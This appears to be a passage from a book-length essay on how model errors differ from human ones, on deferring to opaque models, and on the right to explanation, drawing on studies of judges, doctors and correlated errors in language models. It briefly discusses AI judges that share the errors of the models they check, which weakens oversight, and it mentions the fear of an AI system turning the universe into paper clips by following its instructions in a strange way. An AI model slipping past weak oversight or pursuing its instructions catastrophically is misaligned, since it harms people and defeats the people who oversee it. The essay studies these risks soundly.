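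## How model errors differ from human errors

People rely on proxies too. When a model takes over a decision from a judge or a doctor, its errors replace theirs, so the case for using it depends on how the two sets of errors compare, and not only on their rates.

### Defendants' faces and detention decisions

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to jail the defendant until trial. By law, the decision should depend on the defendant's predicted risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, and found that defendants' faces also partly predict judges' decisions. They trained models to predict the judge's decision rather than the defendant's behaviour. A model that used the charge, prior record, age, gender and police photograph had an AUC of 0.780, and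 a network given only the photograph had an AUC of 0.625. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so the photograph-only network achieved 45 per cent of the full model's improvement over guessing.

Judges jailed about 23 per cent of defendants. The rate differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions based on their faces and the quarter with the lowest. It differed by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent crimes and those arrested for non-violent crimes.

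Race, skin colour, age, gender and the facial features that psychologists had already studied, such as apparent trustworthiness, explained less than a quarter of the variation in the network's predictions. To find out what else the network had detected, Ludwig and Mullainathan altered synthetic faces until the predicted chance of detention rose or fell, and asked people recruited online to describe what had changed. They repeatedly mentioned how well groomed the face looked and how wide or heavy it was. Judges detained the best-groomed quarter of defendants at a rate 5.5 percentage points lower than the worst-groomed quarter, and those with the heaviest faces at a rate 7 points lower than those with the thinnest. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not recognised either pattern.

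The face is some evidence of risk, since it predicted rearrest among the defendants whom judges released, but this link was too weak to explain how strongly the face predicted detention. The detention rate rose by 0.70 for each unit of the network's face-based prediction and by 0.61 for each unit of predicted rearrest risk. If judges had used the face only as a guide to risk, rearrest risk would have had to rise by 0.70/0.61, or about 1.14, for each unit of the face-based prediction. Among released defendants it rose by 0.61, roughly half as much. Nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done, but the link would have had to be nearly five times as strong among them to make up the difference. Rearrest is also a flawed measure of risk, because the police may react to the same faces. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges were making errors.

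The judges also read arrest reports and heard statements that the model never received, so the correlation does not prove that changing a defendant's face alone would have changed a decision. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this directly, but on members of the public, whom they gave criminal records with randomly altered photographs and asked to decide as a judge would. The participants chose to jail defendants more often when they looked less well-groomed or had thinner faces. They were relying on a proxy in the same sense as a network that responds to a marker on an X-ray.

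### Chest pain and missed heart attacks

Doctors' errors are easier to establish, because records often show what happened to the patient afterwards. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, examined 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a highly ranked American hospital. A doctor who suspects a blocked artery in the heart can order a stress test or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries to look for the blockage. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, using 16,405 features known when the patient arrived.

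Doctors tested many patients who had little to gain. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1 per cent of tests led to treatment, compared with 55 per cent in the highest tenth. Testing the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million for each year of life saved. Doctors also left some high-risk patients untested. In the highest-risk group of untested patients, 15.6 per cent died or had a serious heart problem within 30 days, although clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when that risk is 2 per cent. The average cost of testing, $89,714 per year of life saved, looked like good value and so concealed both errors.

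A doctor who disagrees with a model may have information the model lacks. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that tests would have found 2,738 blockages among the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested, ten times as many as the doctors' tests had found in the same sample. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added electrocardiograms, which doctors had seen but the model had not, predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients. They therefore relied on patients' outcomes rather than the model's predictions, and also compared staff shifts that tested at different rates. High-risk patients who happened to arrive during the shifts that tested most were about a third less likely to die in the following year, a difference of roughly 2.5 percentage points.

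The doctors' errors seem to come from relying on too few features and giving too much weight to the most obvious ones. The model that best predicted whom the doctors would test used 49 features, while the one that best predicted who needed treatment used 224. The doctors weighted most of the 49 fairly well, but they treated chest pain as stronger evidence of a heart attack than it is. Patients who complained of it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk. Overweighting chest pain is likely to harm patients who are having a heart attack but whose only symptoms are nausea and weakness.

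### Which cases the errors fall on

These studies suggest asking how frequent a decision-maker's errors are, which cases they fall on, whether other decision-makers make them too, and whether an observer could foresee them. Two doctors may each be wrong about one patient in ten but differ in the other three ways. One may order needless tests for healthy people while the other sends home patients who are having heart attacks. If they err on different patients, a second opinion can catch many of their mistakes, but it can't catch the ones they both make. A nurse who knows that a doctor overlooks heart attacks without chest pain can watch for those patients, but she can't guard against errors that follow no pattern she knows.

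A measure called error consistency captures how far two decision-makers err on the same cases. It counts them as agreeing on a case if both are right or both are wrong, and corrects for the agreement to expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. Suppose two judges are each right about 90 per cent of cases. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 of them. If they actually agree on 0.91, then $\kappa$ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. In 1,000 cases, both judges would be wrong about the same 55 people, whereas independent judges would both be wrong about only ten. Zero means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 means that the two always err together.

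Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used this measure to compare people with the image classifiers of the time. In one experiment, people and networks identified objects in pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between people and a standard network called ResNet-50. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the primate brain, so the networks shared many errors with each other and very few with people. These pictures may exaggerate the difference because they are conflict cases by design, and texture is usually a good guide to what an object is. The errors of more accurate networks were more human-like on plain black silhouettes but slightly less human-like on ordinary photographs.

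All those networks are now old, but two later comparisons point the same way. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained two models on separate samples of patients and found that the models agreed with each other much more closely than their main model did with the doctors. In 2025, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. Neither result is an error consistency score, and creative tasks have no wrong answers. Still, they suggest that an organisation which replaces several people with several models may end up with less variety than it had before. (Whether a person and a model working together can make use of their different errors is a separate matter.)

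### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind, covering more than 350 language models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set with more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

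Error consistency counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong, even if they gave different answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a measure that distinguishes between different wrong answers, corrects for accuracy and uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

Shared errors make it less useful to ask several models the same question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right 80 per cent of the time, their majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

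Many developers also use one language model to check another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Choosing a checker from a different company might seem an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why it helps so little. If two models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims they see, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

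$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 25 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same 13 per cent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this overlap to 11 per cent, but halving both error rates at the original correlation reduces it to 5.5 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models that anyone can download, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

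Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and also that it is smaller, both have made a mistake. Counting such contradictions gives a minimum number of shared errors. The count misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because without the right answers these cases can't be distinguished from agreement on the truth.

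Some apparent model errors are human mistakes in a test's answer key. These mistakes can make models' errors look more alike than they are. If two perfect models took a 1,000-question test whose key had 20 wrong answers, both would be marked wrong on the same 20 questions, often for giving the same answer. As models improve, mistakes in the key make up a growing share of their recorded errors, which could explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models share more errors. Mistakes in the key can't explain shared errors on questions whose recorded answers are correct, and nobody can tell how large the effect is without checking the key.

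### When one error follows a person everywhere

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 5 per cent of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is $0.05^{10}$, about one in ten trillion. If they all use one model with the same error rate, the chance is 5 per cent. When 100,000 qualified people apply to all ten employers, there are 50,000 wrongful rejections either way. With independent errors, about 40,000 people are rejected at least once, but only about six are rejected by five or more employers. With a shared model, all ten employers reject the same 5,000 people and accept the rest.

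In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that this difference matters morally. They argue that an arbitrary decision does not usually wrong the person it affects. If one manager rejects an applicant because she dislikes the font on his CV, her reason is bad, but he can apply elsewhere. When many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, an equally bad reason can shut him out of many jobs. Creel and Hellman consider this a moral concern even though each rejection alone might not be. Their argument applies to proxies unrelated to race or sex, which anti-discrimination laws may not cover.

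Real recruiters are not independent either, since many of them may share the same prejudice. The overlap that models produce should therefore be compared with the overlap that already exists among recruiters, which is seldom known. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap among models in a simulation with real CVs and job descriptions, in which every firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from 20, about 20 per cent received none. When all the firms used the same model, the figure was necessarily 75 per cent. Not all of this exclusion is wrongful, because some applicants are unsuitable for the job.

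In a second simulation, 30 firms each had one place to fill and there were 60 applicants, so the same number of people found work however the firms ranked them. Those who were hired got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because they received several offers and could choose. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Under random rankings, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but with a shared model they were only about twice as likely. Independent errors therefore favour people who have the time to keep applying. The better matches do not resolve Creel and Hellman's complaint, however, because it concerns the people who were left out, and the average match quality counts only those who got jobs.

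Creel has since argued, with Shomik Jain and Ashia Wilson, that when people use machine learning to allocate scarce resources, the allocation should be partly random. Randomizing would spread the errors among more people. It works best among applicants with similar scores, where a lottery reduces accuracy only slightly. Someone who scores very low because of a proxy would gain little from a lottery among applicants near the cutoff.

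In medicine, the main harm from shared errors is that they weaken second opinions. If a patient doubts a diagnosis and asks another doctor who relies on the same model, the second opinion adds much less than she thinks. But a shared error may also be easier to correct. The developer of the health-cost algorithm could reduce its bias for every customer by changing one label. Changing doctors' habits is harder, and encouraging them to test less can do harm. On the shifts with the lowest testing rates, staff tested 5.8 per cent of the highest-risk patients in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study, compared with 32.3 per cent on the shifts with the highest rates.

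### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

If judges respond to faces without knowing it, it may seem unfair to reject a model because nobody can explain its outputs. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues make this objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They argue that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and that some proposed regulations would therefore hold machines to a higher standard than people. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which explains behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and goals. People normally justify their actions this way rather than by describing their brains, so Zerilli and colleagues think a justification of an algorithm's decision should take a similar form.

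Psychologists have good evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

One difficulty with holding people and machines to a common standard is that machines can malfunction in ways that reasons don't explain. If an automated car drives into a lorry, learning that its software classified the road as clear doesn't help. Engineers need to know which sensor or calculation failed to prevent another crash. There can also be grounds for examining a machine more closely that are unrelated to how transparent people are. For instance, a judge has a right to privacy that a computer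 program lacks.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that people tend to commit themselves to the reasons they give, whereas a post hoc explanation of a model does not change how the model behaves. A recruiter who says she turned someone down for lack of experience can expect criticism if she hires an equally inexperienced person the next day, so she has an incentive to make her explanation true from then on. In follow-ups to the photograph experiment, participants who had been deceived went on preferring the face they had explained choosing. But if LIME wrongly attributes a prediction to age when the model used ethnicity, the model will go on using ethnicity.

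The mechanism is plausible, but Peters's evidence that it works well is weaker. He infers that people's stated reasons are fairly reliable partly from the fact that others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But a lack of complaints may mean only that nobody could see the pattern. In Mecklenburg County, even specialists hadn't noticed that judges favoured well-groomed defendants until a model trained on thousands of cases revealed it. A judge who sincerely says she jails people according to their risk can try to live up to that, but she can't correct for an influence she doesn't know about.

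Peters also argues that an expert's hunches are often less worrying than a model's, because they come from habits formed by weighing reasons during training. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's results partly support this, since doctors gave about the right weight to most of the features they used. But training may also be a source of their error over chest pain, which medical textbooks present as the typical symptom of a heart attack. Peters accepts that experts can absorb bad habits as well as good ones, and claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, which these results don't contradict. His contrast also depends on the explanation and the decision coming from separate systems. A language model produces both, and the reasons it has written can affect what it writes next. This may keep it consistent within a conversation, but changes in wording or irrelevant stories can still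 alter its answers in the next one.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that models may be as transparent as people but still demands more of them, because their hidden processes are different. Hill argues that the processes in people evolved slowly and are stable, uniform and safe, whereas those in AI systems change quickly and differ from one system to another. No human decision-maker would turn the universe into paper clips, but some writers fear that an AI system might do so by following its instructions in a strange way. In a more ordinary example, Hill expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways, while AI may produce new forms of racism and new ways of hiding them.

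The evidence on judges and doctors only partly fits this description. There is some support for stability, since the patterns in judges' decisions held up in data that Ludwig and Mullainathan had set aside until a journal accepted their paper, including the last six months of arrests. But the whole study covered three years in one county. A model that nobody updates is at least as stable, though its replacement may behave quite differently even if its overall score is the same.

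Mullainathan and Obermeyer found both excessive and insufficient testing in a national sample of more than four million visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, so doctors elsewhere seem to make similar kinds of error. How often they make them varies a great deal, as the difference between shifts at the one hospital shows. The available comparisons also give little support to the idea that AI systems' errors are more varied than people's. The image classifiers of 2020 shared more errors with one another than people did, and today's language models also share many errors. Uniformity is not always an advantage, because a person can be misjudged everywhere if every system makes the same error.

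Patients died after doctors failed to test them, so human errors are not safe in the everyday sense. Hill may mean only that they are not catastrophic in unfamiliar ways, a narrower claim that is more convincing. A doctor may give too much weight to chest pain, but she would never diagnose COVID-19 from the letter that marks the left side of an X-ray. Still, human errors aren't always predictable, since people who spend their careers in the courts did not foresee that a heavy face would help a defendant.

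Hill's test is therefore more useful than his verdict. How much to demand of a decision-maker depends on how its errors behave, which has to be measured for the particular model and the people it would replace. It is also reasonable to demand more of models because some tests are easy to run on them and nearly impossible to run on people. A hospital can run its model on 10,000 old records, change only the entry for chest pain, and run it again. A doctor given the same task would tire and begin to guess what the test was about. A developer who skips such tests therefore can't excuse the omission by pointing out that judges and doctors are opaque too.

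## When accuracy is enough to justify deference

Suppose a hospital has tested a model and found that it makes fewer mistakes than the doctors, but can't explain how it reaches its outputs. Some philosophers think the doctors may follow it anyway. They draw on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust their eyesight in the same way, without knowing how the retina works.

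### The case for reliability

Doctors have often used treatments without understanding why they worked. London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that opaque models deserve the same tolerance. He says that putting explainability ahead of accuracy is a mistake where nobody knows the underlying causes of a disease, because with less accurate models some patients go undiagnosed and others have needless tests.

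Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, groups London's argument with two others. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argued that a doctor may trust the chemotherapy dose an opaque system recommends if the system is reliable. Krishnan (2020) argued that explanations aren't needed to prevent discrimination either, because the pattern of decisions across groups is enough to reveal bias. Buijsman thinks all three judge a procedure by its results, much as people may call a system of criminal trials just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough.

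London's argument is strongest when the opaque model is in fact more accurate. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and the readable pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built did slightly better than a random forest. Krishnan's argument also has a gap, because a pattern of outcomes reveals discrimination only if someone has recorded the right outcomes. Researchers found the bias in the health-cost algorithm only because they had a separate measure of illness.

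Results also depend on what people do with a model. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* points out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and an accurate model doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it.

Babic and colleagues accept much of the case for reliability. Paracetamol has relieved pain for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how, and people trust such drugs because of clinical trials and the agencies that oversee them. Babic and colleagues think people can trust a model in a similar way if it is reliable and someone can justify its use morally. Reliability doesn't provide that moral justification, since an accurate forecast of when a patient will die, for example, doesn't settle whether to tell her.

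Comparing predictive models with drugs sets a demanding standard for the models. A randomised drug trial measures what the treatment does to patients, whereas a model's score on held-out data measures how well its predictions match labels from past records. A drug's chemistry also stays the same from one hospital to the next, while the correlation between a proxy and what it stands for may change. There would be much better reason to trust an unexplained model if it had improved patients' outcomes in randomised trials at several hospitals than if it had only a high AUC.

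### Why a test score does not establish reliability

Durán argues in *Beyond transparency* (2025) that a high score is not enough even for a reliabilist. His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions. They reported an AUC of 0.954 and announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals". When they retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that its success didn't come from overfitting.

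Durán denies that these results justify believing that a particular person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any accepted body of knowledge about either. The random-label test can show that the two sets of photographs differ systematically, but not that the difference has anything to do with crime.

Durán calls his own theory computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable algorithm, and an algorithm is reliable if it tends to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not yet arisen. The nursing-home model would fail this standard even though it was right about all 200 of its patients. He looks for reliability in a model's technical performance, including how it performs on unfamiliar data; in the expert knowledge and scientific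 theory used to build it; and in wider scrutiny, such as debate and attempts to replicate the results. Scientists trust a microscope on similar grounds. Its makers used the laws of optics, trained people operate it, and other researchers can check what the operators report seeing.

On this theory, a model may be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark adopted it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. The doctors may have been wrong, but the mismatch would have given a hospital good reason to investigate before deferring to Watson.

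London's argument applies where medicine lacks causal knowledge, while Durán rejects the face classifier partly because it conflicts with what experts know. Rejecting accurate models on that ground could also mean rejecting discoveries. Few doctors would have expected a network to predict blood pressure from a photograph of the retina. Durán says that his indicators come in degrees and that no single one is decisive, but he offers no general rule for weighing them. A sensible policy would treat a conflict with established knowledge as a reason for further tests rather than automatic rejection. Wu and Zhang's classifier could have been tested on photographs of convicted and unconvicted people taken with the same camera, in the same room and on the same day.

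### Treating a model like an expert

Most patients can't evaluate a cardiologist's reasoning, but they still act sensibly when they follow her advice. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) uses this relationship as a guide to relying on opaque models. It starts from the philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 argument that a layperson can have good reason to believe an expert even if he has not examined the evidence, is not competent to examine it and would not understand it.

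Ross adapts these conditions to AI. An opaque model is a candidate for deference if neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale, no transparent model practically could, and nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available. The benefits of success must also outweigh both the harm of failure and that of leaving the task undone. Ross accepts that many existing uses of opaque AI may fail the first condition.

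An emergency physician, unlike Hardwig's layperson, can examine the patient and judge much of the evidence herself, so her situation is closer to that of one expert who disagrees with another.

Patients can also rely on institutions that license doctors and strike off bad ones. Ross hopes that similar bodies will certify models, but she admits that society has had little time to learn which forms of certification work. She suggests counting a network's epochs, or complete passes through its training data, as a stand-in for years of experience. But a doctor's years of practice help to show how the doctor will do on new cases, and more passes through old data can't show this for a model.

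Ross also proposes building several models and checking whether they agree. This would be useful if the models were independent, so she wants them to have different designs and training data. But the language models that Kim and colleagues compared often made the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among separately trained specialists.

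Philosophers usually hold that testimony requires an intention to communicate, which present-day AI systems probably lack. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, replies that people can reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, much as scientists use analogies, and uses Ross's argument as an illustration. The analogy then has to hold in the respects that matter for deference. It often fails in one of them, because many models return a probability for whatever data they receive, whereas a good cardiologist refers a patient with a skin disease to a dermatologist.

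### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

A doctor with good grounds to think that a model is more reliable than she is still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Lange discusses a view called preemptionism, which Linda Zagzebski defended for human authorities. Applied to AI, it holds that the model's output should replace the user's reasons for and against a conclusion. The argument for it, based on track records, is that if the model is right more often than the user, any compromise between their judgements will make the user right less often than simply accepting the model's judgement would.

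The earlier example of the reason $R$ and the proxy $P$ shows how much this argument can establish. Suppose the decision is now about intensive care, which half the patients need. As before, $R$ is right in 90 per cent of cases, the model follows $P$, which is right in 95 per cent, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 patients, both are right for 855, only the model is right for 95, only $R$ is right for 45, and both are wrong for five. The doctor, who can see $R$, will find that it conflicts with the model's recommendation for 140 patients. The model will be right for 95 of these, or 68 per cent.

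So she should defer, even though the model relies on a proxy and she can see the reason. If she followed $R$ in a random half of the conflicts, she would be right about 925 patients instead of 950. The track-record argument is correct about this kind of compromise.

Lange prefers the total evidence view, on which the output is one reason among the user's others. Weighing these reasons properly is different from giving them equal weight. A doctor who weighs $R$ and the recommendation correctly makes the same 1,000 decisions as the preemptionist, who is 95 per cent confident in each. But the doctor who weighs both is 99.4 per cent confident when they agree and 68 per cent confident in the 140 cases where they conflict, so she knows, as the preemptionist does not, which patients most deserve another test.

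More generally, let $r$ be the share of cases in which $R$ is right and $p$ the share in which the model is right at the hospital where the doctor works. When they disagree, the probability that the model is right is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)r}.$$

When the two disagree, the model is more likely to be right exactly when $p$ is greater than $r$. If $r$ is 90 per cent and $p$ is 50 per cent because the proxy's correlation has disappeared, the model is right in only 10 per cent of disagreements.

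### When one error is worse than the other

The calculation so far treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose instead that sending home or to a ward a patient who needs intensive care is $k$ times as bad as admitting one who doesn't. The doctor should then admit whenever the probability of need is above $1/(1+k)$. If the model recommends the ward and $R$ points to the ICU, she should accept the model's recommendation only if

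$$\frac{p}{1-p} > k\,\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

If the model recommends the ICU and $R$ points to the ward, she should accept the recommendation if $p/(1-p)$ exceeds $r/\big(k(1-r)\big)$. The table gives the break-even accuracy for the model when $R$ is right 90 per cent of the time.

| How many times worse a missed patient is | To accept "ward" against $R$ | To accept "ICU" against $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
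| 2 | 94.7% | 81.8% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 97.8% | 64.3% |

If missing a patient is three times as bad as a needless admission, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time is accurate enough for the doctor to defer to when it recommends the ICU, but not when it recommends the ward. Her best policy is to admit a patient to the ICU whenever either the model or $R$ supports it. Out of 2,000 patients, half of whom need intensive care, this policy misses five and admits 145 needlessly, which is as bad as 160 needless admissions. Always following the model produces 50 errors of each kind, which is as bad as 200 needless admissions, and relying on $R$ alone is as bad as 400. The mixed policy is therefore better than always following the model, even though it is right for only 92.5 per cent of patients.

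A preemptionist could not adopt this policy, because it requires her to keep using $R$. The track-record argument therefore supports preemption only when accuracy measures everything that matters about the decision.

Whether to defer also depends on the share of patients who need intensive care. Suppose it is 5 per cent, with everything else as before and both errors equally bad. The model is still right 95 per cent of the time overall and in 68 per cent of disagreements, but the 68 per cent is now an average of two very different rates. The model is right 98 per cent of the time when it recommends the ward against $R$, but only 10 per cent of the time when it recommends the ICU against $R$, because so few patients need intensive care that most of these ICU recommendations are false alarms. A doctor who knew only the two overall accuracies would defer in both cases, and would be wrong to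 defer when the model recommends the ICU.

### What a user must know besides overall accuracy

Lange recommends deferring to a proven system by default, but lists four conditions under which users should withhold or reconsider their deference: the question is outside the area where the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not use. The first two are reasons to doubt $p$, while the other two give the user something to weigh against the output. None of these conditions is by itself a reason to overrule the model. In the original example, the doctor reconsiders because of evidence the model did not use, but should still defer.

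To do better than the default, she needs to know whether the proxy's correlation still holds where she works. She could eventually learn this from outcomes, but she may notice a change sooner by tracking how often the model and $R$ disagree. With $p$ at 95 per cent, they disagree on 14 per cent of patients. If $p$ falls to 50 per cent, they disagree on half, and she would probably notice within a few dozen patients, before learning what happened to any of them. A fall to 88 per cent is enough to make deference a mistake when errors are equally bad, but it raises the rate of disagreement only to about 20 per cent, so confirming it might take several hundred patients. A rise in disagreement is also ambiguous, because the same rise could occur if the model were still accurate but the hospital had become worse at measuring $R$.

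She also needs to know what information the model used. As in the earlier example, a second independent reason as good as $R$ would entitle her to overrule the model when both reasons point against it. But if the model's output already reflected both reasons, she would be counting them twice. A hospital can therefore help its doctors by telling them which information the model receives. This is easy even for an opaque model, though the list of inputs doesn't show what the model has inferred from them.

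Finally, it matters which errors come to light and how soon. A patient wrongly sent to a ward may deteriorate within hours, and the hospital will find out. But if the model admits someone who didn't need the ICU, that patient usually recovers, and everyone may credit intensive care. Unless someone looks for these unnecessary admissions, the model will seem better at choosing whom to admit than it is.

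### Hurricane forecasts and prison sentences

These conditions favour deference to a hurricane forecast. Ross thinks predictions of extreme weather are ethically significant because lives depend on them, but that their possible benefits outweigh the disadvantages of opacity. Someone deciding whether to evacuate has almost no evidence of her own about where the storm will be in three days. If her guesses are right 55 per cent of the time and both errors are equally bad, the break-even accuracy for the forecast is only 55 per cent. Three days later, everyone knows where the storm went. The storm takes the same path whether or not people evacuate, so acting on a forecast doesn't hide its errors. Forecasters can build up a record over many storms, which will show whether a proxy has stopped working.

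Even here, a good record may consist mostly of forecasts for ordinary storms, which would make it weaker evidence about a storm that behaves unusually. Officials also can't decide whether to order an evacuation from the forecast alone, because they have to weigh the danger of staying against the dangers and costs of leaving.

Sentencing differs in almost every respect. A judge has read the file and heard the defendant, so she has evidence of her own. If she imprisons him because a tool rates him as high risk, nobody will learn whether he would have reoffended if released, so the tool's record can't show when a harmless person was imprisoned because of it. When people are released, reoffending may take years to appear, and the record usually shows arrests rather than offences. If the correlation a tool relies on disappeared, courts could go on using the tool for years before anyone could prove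 it.

Sentencing also differs from hurricane forecasting in that the judge holds something against the defendant, who can reasonably ask what it is. A forecaster holds nothing against the people who live on the coast, and more data would not change this difference.

### The right to an explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced the IMPACT model to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its outputs to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain the firings. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people in their position have a right to an explanation. Her argument does not depend on the model's error rate, because even if every fired teacher had performed poorly, the remaining teachers would not have known what the city expected of them.

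The right to explanation protects what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them and contesting mistakes. It matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, schools and the labour market. Vredenburgh thinks decision-makers in these institutions owe people two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it. A causal explanation describes what generally produces the outcome the rule rewards, so that people can adjust their behaviour.

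Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of unfairness is not enough. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father and wouldn't know what to make of a "red". To contest the score, they need to know why the employer thinks the test is relevant to the job.

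The obvious objection is that a simple explanation may be too vague to use, while a detailed and personal one would be expensive to produce. Vredenburgh replies that a general description of the rule is often enough. For example, an Australian system for detecting welfare fraud assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to many people with seasonal work. A fruit picker who learned of this assumption could see what had gone wrong without reading any code.

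This reply works well for the Australian system because it followed a simple rule. For a neural network, Vredenburgh relies on simpler models with matching outputs, which may not use the same features as the original. Proxies are also a problem for her causal explanations. A bank may truthfully tell an applicant that people who reduce their debts are more likely to repay loans. But if the model's output depends on his postcode instead, he can reduce his debts and be refused again. Explaining a model honestly therefore requires testing what its output depends on.

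Holm (2023) argues in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* that validation may sometimes be enough for a clinician to rely on an output, but not when clinician and patient are supposed to decide together. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends a double mastectomy for a patient and lists the likely side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate, but not why it ranks this treatment above the others. Holm also points out that no prediction can settle what she should do, because that depends partly on what she values.

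A patient in this position needs to know how likely each treatment is to work, how certain that is, and what living with the result would be like. She might learn most of this from trials comparing the treatments, but none of it from a heat map of her scan. This supports the view of Babic and colleagues that a justification matters more than an account of how the model works. However, a doctor whose only support for the operation is the model's output can't give that kind of justification. According to a summary, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes a more favourable view of explanation methods, saying that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions.

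Buijsman proposes to avoid the conflict by changing the model's role. An opaque system may support a high-stakes decision as long as a person makes it on grounds she can explain without mentioning the system. For instance, a model might select patients for a second examination, and a doctor would then admit those whose breathing or blood pressure requires it. The doctor can explain every admission, but may be unable to explain why the model passed over other patients, because it could have selected patients using a hidden proxy.

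### Loomis and the limits of discretion

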